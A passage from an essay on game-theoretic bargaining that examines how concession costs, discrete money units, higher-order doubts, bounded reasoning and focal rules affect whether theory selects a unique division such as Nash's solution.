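Conceding might lose a politician votes, put a union official at risk of dismissal, or cause a loss of face. Following Schelling, Dutta treats this apparent weakness as a source of strength, because a player who would suffer more by conceding is harder to force into a concession.

Suppose two players are dividing 100 dollars. Both care only about expected dollars, have a discount factor of 0.9, and lose another 9 dollars for each dollar they concede. They expect to divide the money 90:10, now or in any later round, but player 2 asks for 10.50 dollars. Conceding would leave player 1 with 89.50 − 4.50 = 85 dollars, while waiting would bring 90 a round later, worth 81 today, so player 1 concedes. Player 2 would get only 5.50 by conceding, but 10 a round later, worth 9 today, by waiting, so player 2 sticks.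 Player 1 will pay more to avoid a round's delay because it costs player 1 nine dollars and player 2 only one. Since player 2 can gain 50 cents by asking for more, the 90:10 division is not an equilibrium.

This no longer works at 50:50. If player 2 asks for more than 50 cents extra, player 1 prefers to wait. If player 2 asks for less, both players would rather concede than wait, so they can expect player 2, who caused the clash, to back down.

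| Cost of each dollar conceded | Divisions that remain: dollars to player 1 |
|---|---|
| $1 | 33.3 to 66.7 |
| $9 | 47.4 to 52.6 |
| $99 | 49.7 to 50.3 |

As the concession costs grow, only one division is left, and it belongs to Kalai's family of proportional solutions, which includes equal gains. The ratio of player 1's utility to player 2's approaches γ(1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1), where γ is the ratio of player 1's concession cost to player 2's and the δs are their discount factors. If player 1's concession cost is twice player 2's and they are equally patient, player 1's utility approaches twice player 2's.

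Unlike Nash's solution, this result depends on the scale of the players' utilities. Dutta borrows an example from Kalai in which two players divide 100 chips. If each chip is worth a dollar to both, they take 50 chips each. If a chip is worth three dollars to player 1 but still one dollar to player 2, player 1 gets 25 chips and player 2 gets 75, so both earn 75 dollars. Player 1 now loses more from delay, but conceding a chip is no more embarrassing than before, so player 1 is more willing to concede. The scale matters because the model measures utility against the cost of backing down.

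Other assumptions about commitment lead to other solutions. In another economic model, attempts to commit rarely succeed, and the outcome approaches Nash's solution as their probability of success shrinks.

Dutta's unique prediction also requires players who know each other well. He assumes they never follow a plan if both would prefer one they would have followed after a different history. This condition, called renegotiation-proofness, rules out delay. Without it, higher concession costs make longer delays possible, and players can use the prospect of delay to sustain other divisions. For instance, with a cost of 9 dollars per dollar conceded, allowing a single round of delay raises Dutta's upper limit on player 1's share from 52.6 to 67.9 dollars. Players with stationary strategies would reach the same narrow range as players who know each other well, but agents in a commitment race may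 be strangers with no shared expectation of either renegotiation-proof or stationary play.

The players in Dutta's model also see both demands before deciding whether to back down, and if neither does, they lose only one round. Kokotajlo's drivers throw away their steering wheels without knowing what the other has done, and they cannot get them back. This is like the extreme case of Dutta's game in which nobody can ever concede. The game then becomes a repeated demand game, and every efficient division is an equilibrium again, as is endless disagreement. Most of these equilibria disappear as long as players can back down, even if doing so carries a very large penalty.

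Finally, Dutta's players know each other's costs and patience from the start and can work out everything that follows. Neither could gain by committing before finding out more, so the model does not have to explain when a player should stop thinking.

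## What bounded agents imply for ideal bargaining theory

Dutta's model selects a single division only in the limit, as the penalty for backing down grows without bound. Many of the precise predictions in bargaining theory are also limits. In Nash's demand game, uncertainty about which demands are compatible has to shrink to zero, and in Young's populations, the probability of mistakes does. These results suggest that a theorist could defend an ideal solution by modelling slightly imperfect agents, letting the imperfection shrink to zero, and taking the division they approach as the answer for perfect agents. This defence works only if the answer doesn't depend on which imperfection the theorist chose or how it shrank.

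### The Nash programme

According to *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024), axioms provide no constructive framework for a realistic negotiation. In the Nash programme, economists try to fill this gap by looking for a procedure, with definite moves for each player, whose equilibrium is the division that the axioms select.

Frederik Zeuthen, and later John Harsanyi, studied a procedure in which the players make concessions in turn. Each player works out the largest risk of breakdown they would accept to get their own demand instead of the other's offer, and the player who would accept less risk concedes. In the 100-dollar example, suppose player 1 demands 90 dollars and player 2 demands 50. Player 1 would get 50 by giving in, so would hold out at any risk up to (90 − 50)/90, or 44 per cent. Player 2 would get only 10, so would hold out at any risk up to (√50 − √10)/√50, or 55 per cent. Player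 1 therefore concedes. The player whose proposal gives the smaller product of utilities (here 285 against 354) always concedes, so the concessions lead towards Nash's solution.

Such a result shows that people can arrive at Nash's solution without caring about his axioms. Several quite different procedures lead there, which counts in the solution's favour. But each result is only as convincing as its procedure. Zeuthen's process assumes that the player less willing to take a risk gives way, and a different procedure, Moulin's auction for the right to propose, leads to Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution instead.

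The results also depend on what counts as an equilibrium. Serrano (1996), in *A comment on the Nash program and the theory of implementation*, shows that among the major cooperative solutions, only the core meets a condition necessary for implementation in ordinary equilibrium. The core is the set of outcomes that no group of players could improve on by itself. With two players, it contains every efficient division that leaves neither worse off than disagreement, which is the range that bargaining theory is meant to narrow. A procedure can pick one division from that range only under a stricter kind of equilibrium, such as subgame perfection.

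### Faster offers and smaller coins

Alternating-offers bargaining can stop having a unique division when players can't split a cent, because waiting a round may then cost less than the smallest possible concession. Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit*, work out how quickly offers must follow one another for this to happen.

Suppose the yearly interest rate is 10 per cent, the players make one offer an hour, and both expect to divide 100 dollars 60:40. An hour's delay costs player 2 only about a twentieth of a cent, so every division into whole cents, including 60:40, is subgame-perfect.

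| Time between offers | Largest sum for which this argument supports every division |
|---|---|
| One day | $36.50 |
| One hour | $876 |
| One minute | about $52,600 |
| One second | more than $3 million |

These figures assume that both players care only about expected dollars. Risk aversion makes the condition stricter. For 100 dollars, it holds between two risk-neutral players once offers are less than about 8.8 hours apart, but with player 2's square-root utility, offers must be less than about 4.4 hours apart.

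The players can then also sustain delay and waste. They could wait until the thousandth round to agree on 30 dollars each, leaving 40 unclaimed, because anyone who departed from the plan earlier would get nothing.

If the time between offers stays fixed while the smallest unit of money shrinks toward zero, every equilibrium converges to Rubinstein's division, but if the unit stays fixed while offers speed up, any division can occur in equilibrium. The order of the two limits therefore determines whether the theory yields a single division.

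The theory can still be accurate away from the limits. For two equally patient players who care only about expected dollars, the first proposer's equilibrium payoffs generally differ by less than the amount in the table, however large the total. In a million-dollar dispute with one offer a day, that is less than 36.50 dollars, so Rubinstein's division is a very good prediction. With one offer a minute, the difference could be as much as 52,600 dollars, and with one a second, the theory doesn't rule out any division. But the argument for Nash's solution requires the time between offers to approach zero.

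The number of rounds matters too. Suppose player 2 makes the final offer and a round's delay costs less than a cent.

1. In the last round, player 2 gets at least 99.99 dollars, since player 1 would accept a cent.
2. One round earlier, player 2 refuses anything less than 99.99, so player 1 can get at most a cent.
3. The same argument applies in every earlier round.

Player 2 therefore gets almost everything, whether the game has ten rounds or a million. If the game has no last round, every division is possible again. With perfectly divisible money, the outcome of a game with a last round instead approaches that of the endless game as the number of rounds grows.

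Van Damme and his co-authors consider Rubinstein's model unbalanced. They think a theorist should include both a cent and a minute's interest or neither, since both are minor influences. Binmore and colleagues defend the model on the grounds that people judge money more finely than patience. They may well be right about people, but an ideal agent would notice any difference in money and any delay, however small. The choice of which limit to take first therefore depends on a claim about human perception. Lee and Sabourian's bargainers pose a similar problem, since they can reach an efficient deal when attendance is free but never meet when it costs a cent.

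### Small doubts about what others know

Most of these models also assume that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, know that the other knows them, and so on without end. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz ask what happens when this holds only up to some high level. They work with rationalisable actions, which are best replies to some belief about the other player that treats the other as reasoning in the same way. In the demand game, every demand from 0 to 100 dollars is rationalisable, because each is a best reply to a demand for the rest.

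One of their examples adapts a game that Rubinstein published in 1989. Two firms each decide whether to join a project. If both join, each gains 0.4. A firm that joins alone loses 0.6, and a firm that stays out gets 0. When these payoffs are common knowledge, the firms may both join or both stay out.

Now suppose there was initially an even chance that the project was bad, in which case no firm would want to join. Firm 1 finds out whether it is good or bad. If it is good, firm 1's computer sends a message to firm 2's, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a 50 per cent chance of getting lost.

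1. If the project is bad, firm 1 stays out.
2. If firm 2 receives no message, a bad project is twice as likely as a lost message, so firm 2 stays out.
3. If firm 1 sends a message and hears nothing back, the message is twice as likely to have gone missing as the reply. Firm 2 then stays out with a probability of at least 2/3, so joining is worth at most 0.4/3 − 0.6 × 2/3 = −0.27. Firm 1 stays out, although it knows that the project is good.
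4. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

Even after twenty messages, neither firm joins. But suppose the alternative at the start was a project so good that firm 1 would join it alone. Firm 1 then joins in step 1, and the same chain of reasoning now leads to joining. In step 3 joining is worth at least 0.4 × 2/3 − 0.6/3 = 0.07, and both firms join after any number of messages. An observer who could check only the first ten levels of the firms' beliefs could not distinguish these two cases from each other or from common knowledge.

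Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this happens very generally. For any rationalisable action, some nearby set of beliefs makes it the only rationalisable one. A theorist who gets a unique prediction by adding a little doubt to a model has therefore learned little about which outcome is best supported, because a different doubt of the same size would have selected another outcome. Bergin and Lipman's theorem raises the same problem for models that add small mistakes.

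Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, apply the idea to alternating-offer bargaining with a smallest unit of money. They start from an equilibrium in which both players demand everything and refuse every offer, except in one chosen round. For example, player 1 might propose to keep 90 dollars in round seven and player 2 accept. Subgame perfection normally excludes this equilibrium because the refusals are empty threats. But under some beliefs very close to common knowledge, its outcome is the only rationalisable one, so a stricter kind of equilibrium can't exclude it, and both players are nearly certain of it from the start. The same construction works for any division in any round and with any fixed discount factor, so it doesn't depend on rapid offers.

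The required doubts can be far-fetched. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, points out that the original theorem relaxes essentially every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs, which is an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. In bargaining over money, it would allow someone to suspect, at some remote level, that somebody prefers less money to more. Weinstein and Yildiz themselves say that the beliefs they construct for bargainers are complicated and hard to relate to economic facts. This weakens the theorem as a prediction about bargaining, but anyone arguing from limits still has to explain why the small imperfection they chose is the right one.

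### What happens when reasoning stops

In the example with the two firms, a doubt about the project affects behaviour twenty levels up because each firm reasons through every level and assumes the other does too. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) drops part of this assumption. Its players still reason without limit, but their certainty that everyone else does too holds only up to some high level.

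In one of their examples, a project is worth either 2 or −1 to each firm if both join, and a firm that joins alone gets 1 less. Let p be the probability that the project is good. Regardless of what the other firm does, a firm should join if p is above 2/3 and stay out if p is below 1/3. If p is between these values, it should do whatever it expects the other to do. In that range, a firm that thinks about the project but not about the other firm's reasoning could do either. So could a second firm that expects to face such a firm, and a third that expects to face the second. If p is 1/2, both options remain possible even if the firms' beliefs about the project change slightly.

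Here even a trace of limited reasoning is enough to preserve the multiplicity. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* shows, for a related class of games, that both actions can remain reasonable even if finite reasoning is only an extremely remote rumour.

Heifetz and Kets think this helps the theorist, who can again use a principle from outside the model to choose among the outcomes, knowing that small errors in the model won't overturn the choice. But in the models they identify, every strict equilibrium (one in which a player who deviates loses something) is robust to such errors. In the demand game, every efficient division that gives both players something is a strict equilibrium. A small amount of bounded reasoning may therefore allow a theorist to recommend Nash's division, but it would make a recommendation of 90:10 just as robust.

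### A rule for players who cannot talk

Even if no argument shows that one rule is correct, players might use a rule to coordinate. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents so far apart in the universe that they cannot communicate or affect each other. If they reason alike, each one's choice is evidence about what the others choose, so an agent that helps the others has reason to expect help in return. But they still have to settle on the same compromise. Treutlein argues that rules with plausible axioms can serve as focal points, and that Nash's solution is a good candidate.

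A focal rule doesn't have to be the uniquely rational one, but all the players have to pick it. In the 100-dollar example, if player 1 follows Nash and demands 66.7 dollars while player 2 follows Kalai and Smorodinsky and demands 38.2, the demands total 104.9 dollars, so both get nothing. If they swap rules, 4.9 dollars go unclaimed. In Treutlein's model, an efficient outcome requires all agents to maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. He argues against choosing the weights by putting everyone's utilities on a standard scale, because the resulting compromise can leave an agent worse off than no cooperation.

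Treutlein also asks which outcomes such agents could sustain. He uses Wolfgang Spohn's concept of dependency equilibrium, in which each player's action is best given what that action indicates about the others. Both players can cooperate in such an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, because each takes its own cooperation as a sign that the other cooperates too. Treutlein proves a folk theorem that any outcome that makes some players better off than in an ordinary equilibrium, and none worse off, is a dependency equilibrium.

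Nash's solution passes this test if the disagreement point is an ordinary equilibrium, but so does almost every other outcome. In the demand game, both players demanding 100 dollars is an equilibrium in which both get nothing. By the theorem's logic, they could settle for 20 dollars each and waste 60, as long as each took demanding more as a sign that the other would demand everything. The theorem shows that such agents can reach Nash's solution, but the only argument for choosing it is that it is focal.

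The players must also agree on the rule's inputs. Nash's solution needs a disagreement point, and agents who never bargain have no obvious one. Suppose two players care only about expected dollars and both follow Nash, but player 2 assumes that disagreement would leave player 2 with 20 dollars, while player 1 assumes it would leave both with nothing. Player 2 then demands 60 dollars and player 1 demands 50, which are incompatible, so both get nothing. One candidate for the disagreement point is the ordinary equilibrium. Another is the threat point, which results when each player chooses a fallback to strengthen their bargaining position, but Nash's solution can then leave a player worse off than the ordinary equilibrium would. In larger groups, some players may also do better by leaving and making their own compromise.

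### Bargaining power or reason

In Young's model, a population that looks at twice as many past demands as the other gets 80 dollars instead of 66.7. One view is that this reflects bargaining power rather than reason or fairness. The better-informed population could justify its extra 13.3 dollars only by pointing to its larger samples, which gives the other side no reason to think the division is right. On this view, models of limited agents may predict what people will agree to, but they can't replace an account of what ideal agents should agree to.

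The philosopher David Gauthier needed an account of that kind for *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which derives moral principles from a bargain between ideally rational people. His rule minimises the largest relative concession. With two players this gives Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, so in the 100-dollar example each gives up 38.2 per cent of their largest possible gain. Gauthier idealises the bargainers for a moral reason, since a principle that someone accepted only because they were slow to calculate would have little authority over them. But his argument works only if ideal reasoning leads to a single rule, and rationality alone doesn't determine whether that rule is his or Nash's.

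On the opposing view, a standard of rationality makes sense only for agents that could exist, so the theory should include their limits. Nash once appealed to such limits. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, recounts a 1950 experiment in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two people play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times. The only equilibrium outcome was constant defection, but both players defected in just 14 rounds and both cooperated in 60. Flood concluded that the theory had failed. Nash replied that the rounds made up one long game, too long for anyone to reason backward correctly from the last round. Cooperating until the other player defects was then very nearly an equilibrium. The best deviation, defecting in the last round, would have earned one player an extra half penny and the other an extra penny.

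The order of limits strengthens this view, because if the division that imperfect agents approach depends on which imperfection fades first, we can't infer from the limit what a perfect agent would do. The case is strongest for the agents Radner called truly bounded, who don't know everything that follows from what they know. Standard theory can already handle agents who only face a cost of calculation, by treating it as one more cost.

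Even so, an outcome isn't fair or reasonable just because limited agents would reach it. Skyrms discusses a theory of Ken Binmore's that separates the question of which outcomes agents would reach from the question of which are fair. Binmore treats social life as a repeated game with infinitely many efficient equilibria, and morality as a way of choosing one. People imagine that they have an equal chance of being anyone in society and ask which equilibrium they would want. The theory relies on folk theorems for games that may go on forever, but human lives and societies end. Skyrms therefore considers three reasons why cooperation might survive in a finite game, and asks what people would be choosing in each case.

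- If people cooperate because they are unsure of one another's values or rationality, a moral choice between equilibria is a choice of what people should believe about each other. Skyrms compares this to picking an ideology or a propaganda campaign.
- If they cooperate because they accept strategies that are only nearly best, the choice depends on how much they are willing to lose, which varies from person to person.
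- If they cooperate because they can use only simple strategies, they still choose among strategies, and researchers can measure the limits of the people concerned. Skyrms thinks this fits Binmore's theory fairly well.

In the last case, limits on reasoning help determine which agreements people can keep, and the choice among those agreements depends on a separate standard of fairness. Bargaining power may still affect the outcome. Skyrms adds a caveat about societies that include corporations, which can presumably carry out more complicated strategies than a person can. If the only agreements that survive are those a corporation cannot exploit, its greater capacity has already influenced the choice.

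Others doubt that people need to reason their way to an equilibrium at all. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) counted at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium, each with a serious claim to be the right one. He also distinguishes equilibria that players work out by reasoning from those that a population reaches by trial and error. The economist Robert Sugden argues that rules about property and division can develop by trial and error. People come to treat such rules as binding even though they could have ended up with different ones. The philosopher Gerald Gaus gives reasoning a larger role. In his account, reasoning eliminates any rule that someone would find worse than having no shared rule, and social evolution selects one of those that remain.

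Both accounts explain how people can share a rule that Gauthier's ideal bargainers could not have derived. They are less helpful to someone who does badly under that rule. If the custom is to divide the 100 dollars 80:20, player 2 prefers 20 dollars to nothing and loses by demanding more, so the custom is stable and passes Gaus's test. Player 2 has a good reason to follow it, but can still object that a 50:50 custom would have been just as stable.
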